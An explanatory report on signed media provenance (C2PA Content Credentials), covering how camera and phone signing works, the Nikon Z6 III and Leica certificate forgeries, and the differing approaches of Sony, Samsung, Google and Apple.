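# Why signed provenance for media has struggled to be adopted, and the lessons for attesting AI outputs

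## How a signed provenance record works and what it can prove

The provenance of a photograph, video or sound recording is its history: who or what made it, when, and how people or programs changed it afterwards. Digital files have long had room for this information, but anyone with free software can rewrite it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body founded in 2021, publishes an open specification for a record, publicly called Content Credentials, that a camera, editing program or AI generator signs cryptographically so that later readers can detect tampering. According to the news industry's technical standards body, IPTC (2026), by July 2026 the coalition's steering committee included Adobe, Amazon, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony, and more than 400 other organisations had joined. Most media still reaches viewers without a signed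 record. Following one picture through the system as its designers intended it to work may help explain why.

### One news photograph, from camera to social post

When a photographer at a demonstration takes a picture with a camera that supports C2PA, the camera saves the image and builds a manifest, a signed bundle of statements about the file's origin and edits. In a similar example in C2PA's specification, *Content Credentials*, the manifest holds details of the camera, a thumbnail of the picture, and hashes that bind the manifest to the photograph. Each statement is called an "assertion", and two are compulsory: a list of actions (here just "created") and a "hard binding", which is a hash of the file (C2PA, 2025).

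A hash is a short number that a program computes from a file using a fixed algorithm. The common SHA-256 algorithm produces a 256-bit number, whatever the file's size. The same file always gives the same number, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that share one. The journalism institute Poynter calls hashing unforgiving, because changing a single pixel produces a hash that no longer matches the original's.

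The camera then lists the assertions, with a hash of each, in a structure called the claim, and signs the claim. To sign, it uses a private key, a secret number stored in the camera, to compute a value that anyone can check with the matching public key but nobody can produce without the private one. The signature also protects the assertions and the picture, because the claim contains the hashes of the assertions, and one of those assertions contains the hash of the picture. If someone alters a pixel, the picture no longer matches its hash, and the same is true of the assertion that holds the date if someone alters the date. If the forger then corrects the hashes in the claim, the signature no longer matches the claim.

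A public key doesn't identify its owner. A certification authority checks an applicant, then issues a certificate that ties the key to a named company, product or person. C2PA compares this with the web, where an authority confirms that the applicant for a site's certificate controls its domain name. In the C2PA scheme the applicants are makers of cameras and software, so the signature on our photograph belongs to the camera, and the photographer's name appears only if somebody adds it.

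A camera's clock can be wrong, whether by accident or because its owner set it that way, so a manifest can also carry a trusted timestamp. This is an additional signature from an independent service, and it shows that the picture and manifest existed by a given time. A timestamp also keeps the manifest valid after its certificate expires, because a checker can see that the signature was made while the certificate was valid. Cameras at demonstrations are often offline, so the specification lets a program add the timestamp later, provided the certificate has not yet expired. A timestamp added in the evening proves only that the picture existed by the evening, so the reader still depends on the camera's clock for the time of capture.

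The photographer then opens the file in an editing program that also supports C2PA. The program checks the camera's manifest and stores the result. She crops the picture and lightens the shadows. When she exports it, the program writes a second manifest, which lists the edits, names the original picture as a "parent" ingredient, and includes the camera's manifest and a hash of the new pixels. The program signs this manifest with its own certificate. C2PA recommends making manifests only at significant moments such as capture and export, since signing takes effort and may need online services.

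The camera's hash matched the uncropped picture, which is no longer in the file after the crop, so no later reader can repeat that check. The reader has only the editing program's signed record that the check succeeded at import, a limit C2PA describes in its explainer. In a long chain of edits, only the newest manifest can be tested against the picture itself, and for everything older the reader has to trust the software that handled it. The chain can also have gaps. If she had cropped the picture in a program without C2PA support and then gone back to one with it, the list of edits might omit the crop, and C2PA treats the next signer as implicitly vouching for the crop.

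The newspaper's publishing system now makes several sizes of the picture for phones and desktops. Each is a new file with different pixels, so each needs its own signature, and the newspaper has to configure its image servers to keep the manifest. The newspaper can also add its name at this stage. Under current rules only hardware and software may sign a manifest, so the publisher uses a second certificate to sign a separate identity assertion inside it. Validators can check that certificate against IPTC's list of verified news publishers. The newsroom may also remove an assertion, such as one that would identify a person at risk, and the new manifest then records the removal.

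Finally a reader shares the picture on a social network, which resizes and re-encodes it and quite possibly drops the manifest. Suppose the manifest survives and the network signs its own resized copy. Somebody can then run a validator, the software that checks a manifest. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study of these methods, reduce the procedure to three steps:

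1. Find a signed manifest.
2. Check the signature, and check that the signer's certificate is valid and appears on a trust list.
3. Compute the file's hash afresh and compare it with the one in the manifest.

The current specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), defines three grades of manifest. A "well-formed" manifest follows the format. A "valid" manifest also has an intact signature, made within the certificate's lifetime. The certificate's issuer must not have revoked it, meaning withdrawn it early. A "trusted" manifest is valid, and its signer's certificate leads back to an issuer on the validator's trust list. The hash comparison is a separate check on the picture.

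The rest of the system would be of little use without the trust list, because anyone can make a certificate with a famous newspaper's name on it. C2PA introduced an official list with version 2.0 of the specification in January 2024, and since 2025 it has admitted issuers through a formal conformance programme. Validators must include that list for C2PA's own type of signing certificate, but they may add others, and users may keep a private address book of signers they trust. Two correctly built validators can therefore disagree about the same file. They can also disagree about whether a certificate has been revoked, because a validator may skip the online query to the issuer or get no reply, and neither by itself prevents a manifest from counting as valid.

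### Signed metadata beside the alternatives

Metadata is information attached to a file about its content. Older kinds, such as Exif and IPTC, are unsigned. Cameras write Exif fields, which record details such as the date and exposure, while IPTC fields hold information such as captions and credits. One IPTC field, the "digital source type", is a standard code for how a picture was made, for instance by a camera or a generative AI model. Anyone can edit these fields. Young and colleagues describe an attack in which someone changes the date in an authentic photograph's metadata to make a current event look old, and a checking tool that displays unsigned fields then repeats the false date.

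C2PA reuses existing metadata vocabulary. It lets a signer copy Exif and IPTC fields into a manifest, and it uses the digital source type code to flag content that came from an AI system. The code may be identical in ordinary metadata and in a manifest, but in a manifest the statement has a signer and later changes to the code are detectable.

A watermark is a signal embedded in the content itself. An encoder makes slight changes to the pixels or sound, and a matching decoder can still read the signal after moderate alteration. The signal usually carries very little data, often just an identifying number. A fingerprint adds nothing to the file. A program computes a short code from a simplified version of the picture and searches a database for the same or a similar code. Unlike a cryptographic hash, which changes completely when one pixel changes, a fingerprint is designed to tolerate small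 changes. This tolerance causes false matches, so both C2PA and Young and colleagues want a person to review the search results.

| Method | Where the information is | After a platform resizes the picture | What a successful check supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsigned metadata (Exif, IPTC fields) | In the file | Often lost | Little, since anyone can edit it |
| Signed metadata (a C2PA manifest) | In the file or in an online store | Often lost; if kept, the hash fails unless the platform signs the new version | This exact file, these statements, this signer |
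| Watermark | In the pixels or sound | Usually designed to survive | A detector found the signal, with some chance of error or forgery |
| Fingerprint | In a database | Usually still matches | The database holds a similar item |

A watermark can also lead back to a lost manifest. When a program signs a picture, it embeds an identifier as a watermark and puts a copy of the manifest in an online repository. If a copy of the picture later turns up without its manifest, a validator can read the identifier and use it to retrieve the manifest from the repository. A fingerprint search can serve as a fallback. C2PA calls manifests with this backup "durable". It doesn't run a central repository, and in September 2025 its members were still discussing how a validator should find the right repository.

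A recovered manifest cannot prove that an ordinary social media copy is intact. The manifest contains the hash of the signed file, and the resized copy on a social network is a different file, so the hashes will not match. Young and colleagues worked through 60 combinations of results from manifest, watermark and fingerprint checks and found only two situations that justify high confidence: an attached manifest validates and its hash matches, or a watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file in hand. Where the watermark is readable but the hashes differ, they conclude that the content has probably been edited and advise against showing the result to the general public. A recovered manifest is still useful, because a reader can compare its thumbnail with the copy by eye and an investigator can use it to look for the original.

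### What a valid signature proves

In a file with Content Credentials, a matching hash is evidence that the file is unchanged since signing. The signature and certificate are evidence that the named signer made the statements in the manifest, provided that the signer kept its private key secret, the issuer checked its applicants properly and the specification has no security hole (version 2.1, in 2024, closed several publicly disclosed ones). The cryptography provides no evidence about whether the picture shows what happened, although a reader who sees the Content Credentials icon might conclude that it does.

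If a signing camera photographs a good screen displaying an invented scene, the signature will correctly show that the picture came from a camera and that the file is unaltered, even though the event never occurred. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* includes a depth check intended to tell a real three-dimensional subject from a flat image on a screen, which is a sensible addition because the signature alone cannot make that distinction. A staged scene with real actors would presumably still pass the depth check. A genuine photograph can also be published with a false caption, which is not part of the signed file.

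C2PA's guiding principles rule out judging whether provenance data is good or bad, and its specification lets a manifest include assertions that the signing software gathered from elsewhere. NSA's *Content Credentials* (2025), guidance issued with its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts, describes the metadata as claims by an entity that verifiably signs them. Young and colleagues say that trust in the content depends on how far the reader trusts the signer. *Why Content Provenance Won’t Solve the Trust Problem* (Footen, Silverman and Michael, 2026) objects that provenance technology cannot settle what people should believe. The technology's designers hold the same position, though some of the paper's readers may have expected more from provenance.

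A signed record is still useful. If a video circulates under a broadcaster's name, a valid signature containing the broadcaster's identity confirms that the broadcaster published that file. Audiences still have to decide whether to believe the broadcaster, but that problem is older and they have some practice with it.

### Why a missing record says little

C2PA's explainer answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials, but adds that C2PA does not want a two-tier system and that nobody should judge a particular file purely by whether it carries a record. The NSA and its partners also say that a missing record should not automatically make media less trustworthy, because people withhold information for privacy or commercial reasons and much equipment cannot record it.

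How much a missing record reveals depends on adoption. Suppose, for illustration, that one genuine photograph in a hundred reaches readers with its manifest, and no fake does. A missing manifest then raises the odds that a picture is fake by only about one percent. If 95 genuine photographs in a hundred kept their manifests, a missing one would multiply those odds by twenty. Supporters want to reach that level of adoption, and IPTC hopes the absence of a record will one day be enough to signal that content might not be trustworthy. This would disadvantage people who film with whatever they have. Young and colleagues single out citizens recording human rights abuses, who may not have access to formal provenance tools.

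### Origins, and two accounts of adoption

Signed capture began with that group in mind. In *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (2026), Gregory recalls that the human rights organisation WITNESS and the software group Guardian Project started building tools for trustworthy image and video capture about fifteen years ago, after repeated claims that real footage from places like Syria was fake. They pitched the idea to large technology companies, including Apple around 2016, but were too early.

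Adobe founded the Content Authenticity Initiative in 2019. In *Content Credentials & the C2PA*, Parsons and Rosenthol (2024) describe a 2020 meeting in San Jose where 50 organisations began discussing media provenance, and a white paper that followed. Meanwhile, Microsoft and the BBC led Project Origin, which had much the same aim. A Microsoft prototype from this period certified news so that it would reach the audience untampered. The two efforts set up C2PA in 2021 to unify their work, and C2PA released its first full specification in 2022. C2PA writes the standard, while the Content Authenticity Initiative promotes it and publishes free tools. The original purpose was to vouch for authentic media. Disclosing AI-generated content became a second purpose later, and the two have competed for attention since.

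Accounts differ on how far signed provenance has progressed. The Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes it, writes in *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* that 2025 "marked a turning point". It cites a Google phone, the Pixel 10, that made signing available to millions of people; a Sony video camera that signs footage; the conformance programme; and its own membership of more than 6,000.

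PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck*, from June 2025, reports on two weeks with a browser extension that displays Content Credentials on web pages. PetaPixel found the extension "mostly useless" because hardly any photographs online had credentials. It had also asked every camera manufacturer why it was holding back, and found that camera makers and publishers were waiting for each other to adopt the system.

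The promoters count products that can sign and organisations that have joined, while PetaPixel looked at pictures on web pages. PetaPixel published before the Pixel 10 went on sale, so the promoters can fairly say that its verdict missed their best evidence. But even if a phone signs every photograph, a browser extension can read the manifests only when the photographs reach a web page with them still attached.

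## The Nikon camera that signed pictures it had not taken

Even when a manifest reaches the reader, it is useful only if the camera signed nothing but its own photographs. Nikon's first signing camera failed on this point within days. On 27 August 2025, Nikon released firmware version 2.00 for the Z6 III, which added the Nikon Authenticity Service. The service was aimed mainly at media organisations and creators whose work needs a high level of trust (Nikon, 2025). Owners applied for a certificate through Nikon's online service, Imaging Cloud, and loaded it onto the camera. Every photograph would then carry a signed record to prove that a Nikon camera took it. Nikon regarded the function as a beta, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability*, but it was open to the public.

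### What Adam Horshack found

Adam Horshack, a photographer known for detailed technical camera tests, owned two Z6 III bodies and had set up signing on only one. About a week after the update, he got that camera to sign a picture the other had taken, a graphic that read "Hacked by Horshack!". The Content Authenticity Initiative's online checking tool accepted the signed picture. Nikon Rumors published his account on 3 September in *Major vulnerability in Nikon’s C2PA feature on the Z6 III* (2025).

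The weak point was the camera's multiple-exposure function, which blends several exposures into one picture. The camera accepted a picture from another source as one of the exposures without checking where it came from, then signed the result as a picture it had taken. Horshack didn't attack the cryptography. The signature was genuine and the hash matched the file, so the picture would pass validation. He called the function a "soft target", meaning an existing feature that Nikon hadn't hardened against this kind of misuse.

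Nikon had considered part of this problem, and stated in a footnote to its announcement that pictures edited inside the camera get no provenance information. A multiple exposure built on a stored picture is arguably an edit too, but the camera treated it as a capture, presumably because photographers consider it a way of taking pictures.

Later in September, Horshack gave a second demonstration. As he explained in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice*, the camera had now signed an exact digital copy of a picture made with Google's Gemini, which showed a pug flying a commercial jet. A sceptic could have dismissed the first demonstration because it was a photograph of a graphic, and anybody can point a signing camera at a screen. That objection didn't apply to the second, because no camera had photographed the pug, even on a screen. Horshack attributed the wrong colours in the signed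 copy to his own hurried conversion, not to any defence in the camera.

Hogan (2025), in *Content Inauthentication*, thought Nikon could probably fix the flaw simply by making the camera refuse to sign a multiple exposure that starts from an unauthenticated picture. Hogan, who writes about Nikon equipment, was more worried about how the company releases firmware. He wrote that Nikon ships updates before outside technical experts can test them and has no formal process for hearing from those experts afterwards. His own bug reports go through a product manager at Nikon's American branch. He suspects that Nikon fears delays and leaks, though he is guessing as an outsider. Nikon's own testing missed the signing flaw, which one owner with two cameras found in about a week.

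A commentary in *Photo news*, from the German site heise online, went further and proposed that camera makers check one another's new firmware for such gaps, even if that delayed products. The proposal is sensible, but a maker whose camera is late loses sales, while its competitors share any gain in trust.

The same commentary quotes the journalist Michael J. Hußmann, who argues that a camera can securely document a picture's creation only while it stores the file. Apple has since moved the signature earlier, to the sensor, in an iPhone mode that InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) describes.

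### Suspension, revocation and two sets of dates

Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September 2025 and announced the next day that it had suspended the service. In the notice, which PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* quotes, Nikon didn't say what the problem was. Later that month Nikon emailed everyone who had registered. It said the certificates it had issued between launch and suspension "will be invalidated" and owners could no longer use the credentials on their pictures as proof of provenance.

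Accounts differ on when the revocation took effect. The headline of Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* uses the present tense, but the article says that Nikon "will revoke" them, which matches the email. Nikon therefore certainly announced the revocation in September, but it may have taken effect later. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, an April 2026 security study by Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, says that Nikon revoked the certificate of Horshack's camera in November 2025.

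The November date is hard to reconcile with two other facts. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* reports that Horshack forced a validator to check his certificate's status in September, and that the forged pictures failed. The study, dated 23 April 2026, also reports that one validator still accepted the pug "over six months" after the revocation. Six months before that date is late October, so the phrase fits a revocation in September but not November. Nikon most likely revoked Horshack's certificate soon after the email. It may have taken until November to deal with the rest, or the study may have the month wrong.

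### Why the forged pictures still passed

The suspension only stopped owners from installing new certificates. PetaPixel reported that a camera that already had one could keep signing until its owner next connected it to Nikon Imaging Cloud, which removed the certificate. The suspension therefore worked best on honest owners who kept their cameras up to date.

Revocation should have dealt with the remaining cameras, but it works only if validators check a certificate's status with the issuer. C2PA's free software included this check but left it off by default. Horshack asked the developers of c2patool, a free validator, to turn it on. Nikon couldn't do this itself because other organisations write and run the validators.

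The pug picture was still in use as a test case in April 2026, when Golaszewski and colleagues ran it through two validators that C2PA's conformance programme had approved. Adobe's Inspect tool reported the signature as valid, and Verifieddit reported it as invalid. Neither tool showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate, so someone who tried both would have had no way to tell which result was correct. The specification leaves revocation checks optional, partly to protect the privacy of people who view the pictures.

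Photographers who had used the service as Nikon intended lost the proof attached to pictures they really had taken. C2PA's security guidance describes a more selective kind of revocation, in which trusted timestamps let an issuer withdraw some of a certificate's signatures and leave others valid. If a thief copies a signing key on a known date, for instance, signatures with earlier timestamps could remain valid. This wouldn't have helped Nikon's customers, because the flaw was there from the first day of the service and no cut-off date could separate the genuine pictures from the forged ones. Nikon had to withdraw everything or leave every Z6 III signature in doubt.

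The practical damage was probably small. Nikon issued the certificates for only about nine days, and according to heise online's commentary, the flaw probably led to few fakes because so few people used the system. Horshack told PetaPixel that he thought Nikon had done everything it could. But the damage fell on the first customers to adopt the technology, and I would guess that they will be slower to do so next time.

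Nikon promised to announce the service's return once the issue was resolved, but the service has not come back. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026) noted in August 2026 that it was still disabled a year later, and Stout's *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* reported on 2 December 2026 that it had yet to return. Without a relaunch, outsiders have no repaired version to examine and cannot tell what Nikon has changed. Fifteen months is a long time for a repair that Hogan expected to be simple. The fault may have involved more than one function, or the service may have been a low priority for Nikon.

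### The Leica certificate that Leica never issued

An earlier forgery exploited a different part of the system. In late 2023 Leica released the M11-P, the first camera with Content Credentials built in. Within weeks a technology writer made a certificate in the name of "Leica Camera AG" and used it to sign a picture from a Game Boy Camera, a low-resolution toy for Nintendo's 1990s console. The official Verify website listed Leica as the signer and displayed the company's red logo. The site appeared to rely on the name in the certificate without checking who had issued it.

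At that time, outsiders had no good way to make the check either. Neal Krawetz, a forensic researcher and persistent critic of C2PA who later co-wrote the April 2026 study, had also demonstrated false certificates. His *C2PA and Untrusted Certificates* (2024) explains that developers could read signatures from Adobe, Microsoft or the BBC but couldn't independently validate the certificates behind them. The Content Authenticity Initiative then published a temporary list of known certificates. Krawetz disliked this too, because it let a small group around Adobe decide whose signatures counted. He had a point, but somebody has to decide who belongs on any list that would exclude a false Leica certificate.

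C2PA's official trust list has since replaced the temporary one. In a presentation for IPTC, Quinn (2025) explained that the temporary list would get no new entries and that its certificates would gradually expire. Pictures signed while those certificates were valid will still count as valid under the old rules, and the Verify site is due to show them separately from pictures signed under the official list. The official list held only 26 certificates when the blogger Goedecke looked at it. A validator that follows the current specification should no longer accept a home-made Leica certificate as trusted.

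The official list would have made no difference to the pug, because Horshack's certificate really did come from Nikon's service.

### Who can get a professional camera that signs

Leica makes signing the easiest to get. It builds the function into several models, using a dedicated chip, and The Phoblographer points out that anyone who buys one of these cameras gets it. Buyers don't have to apply for access.

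While Nikon's service ran, it was available only in selected countries, and photographers had to register and apply to use it. Nikon warned that switching it on would reduce the number of shots a photographer could take in a continuous burst, which matters a lot in sport and news. Nikon's own editing apps couldn't add their changes to the record, so a photographer who wanted an unbroken history had to edit in other software.

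Canon launched a signing system in May 2026, but only for news organisations. Sony had restricted its system in the same way since field trials began in 2023, then opened it to individual photographers on 2 December 2026. Between Nikon's suspension and that date, Leica was therefore the only one of the four makers, Canon, Sony, Nikon and Leica, to offer signing to independent photographers. Fujifilm and Panasonic support the standard but, as Stout notes, have not released a signing system.

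Sony charges individuals $24.99 a year for a licence that lets a compatible camera sign still pictures. Ten models qualify, including the Alpha 7 IV, the Alpha 1 II and two cinema cameras, the FX3 and FX30. A separate service, Camera Verify, produces a web report that the photographer can share as a link. Its free plan includes one credit a month towards these reports, after a bonus of 30 in the first month. The basic plan costs $7.99 a month for 30 credits, and the advanced plan costs $19.99 a month for 100. With the licence, a year costs about $121 before tax on the basic plan and about $265 on the advanced plan.

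For this money, the photographer gets a page that shows that a Sony camera took the picture and when, and summarizes later edits. The page can include the result of Sony's depth check, although the check is inconclusive in some conditions. Sony suggests posting the link on social media or sending it to clients with the finished work. Photographers can withhold some details, and they can show that an edited picture came from a camera without handing over the original file.

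The link also helps on social networks that drop the manifest, because the report stays on Sony's website and the photographer can put its address in the post. The proof then works only if Sony keeps running the service and viewers click the link.

The most likely customers are photographers who have to convince a client, an editor or a competition jury that their work isn't AI-generated. For them, $25 a year is little compared with the price of the camera. Others have less reason to pay, at least until the people who buy or publish their pictures start asking for signatures. Individual photographers also can't use Camera Verify for video yet, because Sony added that feature in March 2026 for news organisations only.

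## Signed photos on phones from Samsung, Google and Apple

Phone makers can put signing into cameras that people already carry, without asking them to apply for a certificate. Samsung, Google and Apple have all done so since early 2025, but they chose to sign different things. At launch, Samsung's Galaxy S25 signed only pictures that its owner had edited with AI. Google's Pixel 10 signs the photographs that its camera app takes. Apple's iPhone 18 Pro signs a photograph only if the owner first switches to a special mode, and it uses Apple's own system instead of C2PA's.

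### Samsung signed AI edits, Google signs photographs

When someone used an AI tool on a Galaxy S25, for example to remove a bystander from a picture, the phone attached Content Credentials to the result, but it attached nothing to ordinary photographs. PetaPixel called this backward. It argued that a photograph is very hard to prove fake but easy to prove real and unchanged, so makers should start by signing real photographs. Once all of those had a record, it argued, nobody would need to label AI pictures. PetaPixel also blamed the Content Authenticity Initiative, whose marketing had shifted towards proving that something was AI-generated as concern about AI grew.

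Samsung's record lets people who receive an edited picture from someone honest know that it was edited. But someone passing off an edited picture as real is better off without the record, including when a social network removes it. A photographer who had to defend an unedited picture would carefully preserve a record, but the S25 didn't create one for unedited pictures.

Google described a different policy on its security blog in September 2025. The Pixel Camera app attaches Content Credentials to every JPEG photograph it takes. Google Photos, the company's storage and editing app, adds to that record when the owner edits the picture, with or without AI. If a picture has no record, the app starts one when the owner edits it with AI. Google explained the policy by citing research on an "implied truth effect", in which people tend to believe that unlabelled pictures are real if only AI pictures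 have labels. It wanted people to distinguish between media with proof of how it was made and media without it.

The Pixel keeps its signing keys in the Titan M2, a separate security chip. Before Google's certification authority issues a certificate, the phone must supply signed evidence that the key is in a genuine device and that the genuine camera app requested it, so an impostor app should get no certificate. The phone uses each key and certificate for only one picture, so nobody can link two photographs from the same Pixel by comparing their certificates. Google also says it doesn't log details, such as internet addresses, that could connect a certificate with a user. The phone can produce trusted timestamps even when offline.

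C2PA's conformance programme grades how well a product protects its keys and its signing process. The Pixel Camera app received Assurance Level 2, the highest grade then defined. The grade doesn't guarantee that every statement in a manifest is true, and the security study by Golaszewski and colleagues reports altered location data on Pixel photos.

If a file comes directly from the phone, a missing record means something different under each policy. An S25 picture without a record probably has no AI edits, unless somebody removed the record. A Pixel 10 photograph presented as untouched should have a record, so an editor who finds none can reasonably ask why. An iPhone 18 Pro photograph usually has no record because the phone signs only on request.

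| | Galaxy S25 at launch | Pixel 10 | iPhone 18 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the phone signs | Pictures edited with AI | Photographs from the camera app, and AI edits | Photographs taken in Reference mode |
| What the owner has to do | Nothing | Nothing | Choose the mode before taking the picture, then ask Apple's servers to develop it |
| System | C2PA | C2PA | Apple's own |
| A file straight from the phone has no record | Probably no AI edit | Unusual | Normal |

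Most people see a picture only after it has been through a social network or a messaging app, and they rarely know which phone took it. They can therefore infer little from a missing record under any of the three policies.

### How Apple's "digital negative" works

Apple (2026) announced Reference Image with the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, which went on sale on 18 September 2026. Owners must turn the feature on in the camera settings. 9to5Mac's *Apple is working on a way to authenticate that a photo came...* reported, from a test version of the software, that they must then select Reference mode before taking a picture, because an ordinary photograph lacks the data Apple needs to authenticate it later.

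Each point on a phone's camera sensor measures only one of three colours, so software has to work out the other two. It then corrects for the lens, adjusts the tones and compresses the file. In a technical post published on 15 September, Apple (2026) argued that earlier systems sign too late, at the end of this process. An attacker could feed false pixels into the connection between the sensor and the rest of the phone, or take over the operating system and change the picture, and the phone would sign the result.

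In Reference mode, the sensor restarts in a restricted state and signs the raw pixel values immediately after capture. Even the sensor's own firmware cannot modify them. Gregory, whom Apple briefed before the launch, says that each sensor generates its own key pair when it first starts up on the production line and never releases the private key, and that Apple certifies the public key. A few details, such as the focal length and the limits of the digital zoom, come from outside the sensor. The Secure Enclave, a security processor in the phone, signs these details separately, and these details cannot alter the pixels.

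Apple uses signed time tokens, rather than the phone's clock, to establish the time of capture. The phone fetches a token from Apple about every 15 minutes on average and keeps the latest one. The sensor signs that token together with the pixels, which proves that the picture is no older than the token. After the capture, the phone fetches another token to set the latest possible time of capture. If the two tokens arrived at 14:00 and 14:11, the record shows that the picture was taken between those times.

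If the phone is offline, it adds the upper limit when it reconnects, so the range of possible capture times may grow to hours or days. That range still provides more information than an ordinary C2PA timestamp, which sets only the upper limit and so cannot show that a picture is a month old if the camera's owner had set the clock forward.

Apple calls the resulting file a "secure digital negative". It stays on the phone until the owner chooses to develop it, so many negatives may never be developed. To develop one, the phone sends it to Private Cloud Compute, servers that Apple designed so that nobody, including Apple, can see the data they process. According to TechSpot's *Apple details how the iPhone 18 Pro can cryptographically prove a photo* (2026), the servers check the signatures from the sensor and the Secure Enclave and confirm that both parts belong to the same iPhone. They then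 turn the raw data into a JPEG, using only the processing needed to make it viewable, and add Apple's signature. This signature combines RSA-3072, a conventional method, with ML-DSA-87, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers.

The owner ends up with an everyday photograph, which they can edit freely, and a reference image. They can switch between the two in the Photos app, and anything erased from the everyday photograph is still visible in the reference image. The phone moves the negative to the deleted photos and permanently deletes it after 30 days unless the owner restores it.

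Apple also planned for forgeries. Private Cloud Compute gives each picture a confidence score based on whether its raw data has the physical characteristics Apple expects of its sensors. If Apple finds a problem, it can revoke a single picture or every picture from one sensor, which requires knowing which sensor took each picture. *Apple's Verified Photography System* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Apple as saying that its revocation service keeps a private record of picture numbers and sensors but never has access to the images.

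Each viewer's device stores lists that it uses to check whether Apple has revoked a picture. Because the check happens on the device, Apple doesn't learn which pictures anyone views, and the public doesn't learn who took a revoked picture. C2PA makes revocation checks optional, which helped a forged Nikon picture pass verification for months. Apple runs the signing service and writes the viewing software, so it can make the check a normal part of viewing. A design flaw shared by every sensor would be harder to handle, because Apple would have to decide whether to revoke everyone's pictures.

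### Why Apple built its own system

Apple has two main complaints about systems based on C2PA. The first is that these systems attach provenance after capture and certify edits from then on, so a failure anywhere in the editing chain can corrupt the record without the viewer being able to tell. The second is that they can tie a picture to a public identity, either a device or a person, which may put photographers who work in dangerous places at risk.

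The complaint about editing is fair, since a reader of a C2PA record has to trust the software behind every manifest except the newest. Apple avoids this problem by not certifying edits. It shows what the sensor recorded and leaves the viewer to compare that with the edited picture. This works well if someone has removed a person from the background. It helps less with a crop or a change of tone, because the viewer can see the difference but still has to decide whether it matters. People usually publish the edited picture, which has no proof of its own.

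Apple's privacy criticism fits some C2PA products better than others. Nikon issued certificates to registered owners for their cameras, and each certificate could be used to link the pictures from one camera. Google's C2PA system avoids this with single-use certificates. A commenter on Schneier's post thought Apple could have done everything with C2PA and gained interoperability. He may well be right about the finished JPEG, which could presumably hold a C2PA manifest signed by Apple. But Apple couldn't have made other companies' validators check its revocation lists.

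To mark AI edits, Apple promised to add support for SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, later in 2026 and to include it in most edited pictures. An iPhone could then flag an AI edit, as Samsung's phone did, and prove that a photo is an original capture, as Google's phone does, but it would use a separate system for each.

### What critics doubt about the design

Gregory welcomed Reference Image as "a serious piece of engineering" and thought its method of capturing photographs was the most reliable so far. He also praised Apple for separating trust in a picture from the identity of the photographer, and for preparing a response to failures. His praise is more credible because he has worked on C2PA's guiding principles and its study of possible harms, and has no obvious reason to favour a rival system.

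But one of his questions was whether Apple's fraud analysis can recognise a photograph of a screen, which Apple's post didn't specify. Developers on Hacker News and Reddit raised the same doubt, according to InfoQ. The doubt is serious because when a real iPhone photographs a monitor, the sensor data does come from an iPhone sensor, so the image has no obvious reason to fail a check for the sensor's normal characteristics. Apple would need another test to detect flat or glowing subjects. Gregory notes that specialist capture apps have had such tests for some time, and Sony's cameras measure depth for the same purpose.

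Apple guarantees "a real photograph, captured by a real sensor", and a picture of a monitor meets that description. The guarantee therefore doesn't establish that the pictured event happened, which is a serious gap for photographs meant as proof, the kind the same post begins with. The negative may help an investigator a little, because it keeps the full frame even if the photographer zoomed in, and so might show the edge of a monitor. The photographer would have to hand over the negative before the phone purges it.

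The confidence score comes from an AI model whose workings Apple keeps private. Gregory accepts the secrecy because publishing the details would help attackers. However, the score is a probability, unlike the signature check, which either passes or fails. If a sensor started to behave oddly for an innocent reason, such as damage, Apple could revoke all the pictures it took, and the photographer would find it hard to dispute the score without knowing how the model works.

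A commenter on Schneier's post worried that somebody might deliberately compromise a journalist's phone so that Apple would invalidate all the evidence on it. Apple can revoke individual pictures, which reduces the danger if Apple can tell the forged ones from the rest.

Viewers also have to trust Apple more than they would any one member of C2PA. They check Apple's own signature, which is the same on every reference image. The sensor's signature, which would let an outsider check Apple's work, is in the negative but not in the finished file. Another of Schneier's readers observed drily that Apple, rather than the photographer or an institution, will vouch for a picture after it is uploaded to Apple's servers.

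Apple responds that outsiders can audit Private Cloud Compute and that the processing of the pixels is publicly verifiable. That is a reasonable answer for the processing, but not for a scoring model that Apple keeps secret. Many companies issue certificates in C2PA's system, so no single failure affects every signature, but viewers are exposed to mistakes by any issuer on the trust list. Devices check Apple's finished images locally, so people don't need its service to view a picture. If Apple closed the service, though, owners could no longer develop their remaining negatives.

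Few people could use the feature at launch. Only the main camera on the two iPhone 18 Pro models supports it. MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* (2026) reported that Apple would leave the feature out in China at first because of regulatory requirements. Owners in the European Union wouldn't be able to take reference images at launch, although they could develop and view them.

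Before the launch, PhotoWorkout's *The iPhone Is Getting a ‘This Is Real’ Button in iOS 27* predicted that roughly 1.5 billion iPhones would gain the feature. That would have made sense if the feature needed only a software update, but older iPhones don't have a sensor that can sign. The number of capable phones will therefore grow only as people replace older ones, and only some owners will turn the feature on. In the meantime, regulation may push other makers to adopt signing, since California will impose a provenance duty on makers of capture devices from 2028.

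PhotoWorkout also warned of a "walled-off authentication silo", because Leica, Sony, Nikon, Canon and Google had all adopted C2PA. A picture desk that receives photographs from a Leica, a Pixel and an iPhone now needs two kinds of check. Apple offers programming interfaces that let other companies' apps display reference images, but only on iPhones, iPads and Macs. Apple named no social network, news organisation or app that would use them in its announcement, and just before the phone's release Gregory described third-party viewers as a promise for the future. At launch, the comparison was mainly useful to people with the Photos app and a recent Apple operating system. A newspaper could check a reference image on a Mac and publish the picture under its own Content Credentials, but its readers would have to take the newspaper's word for the check.

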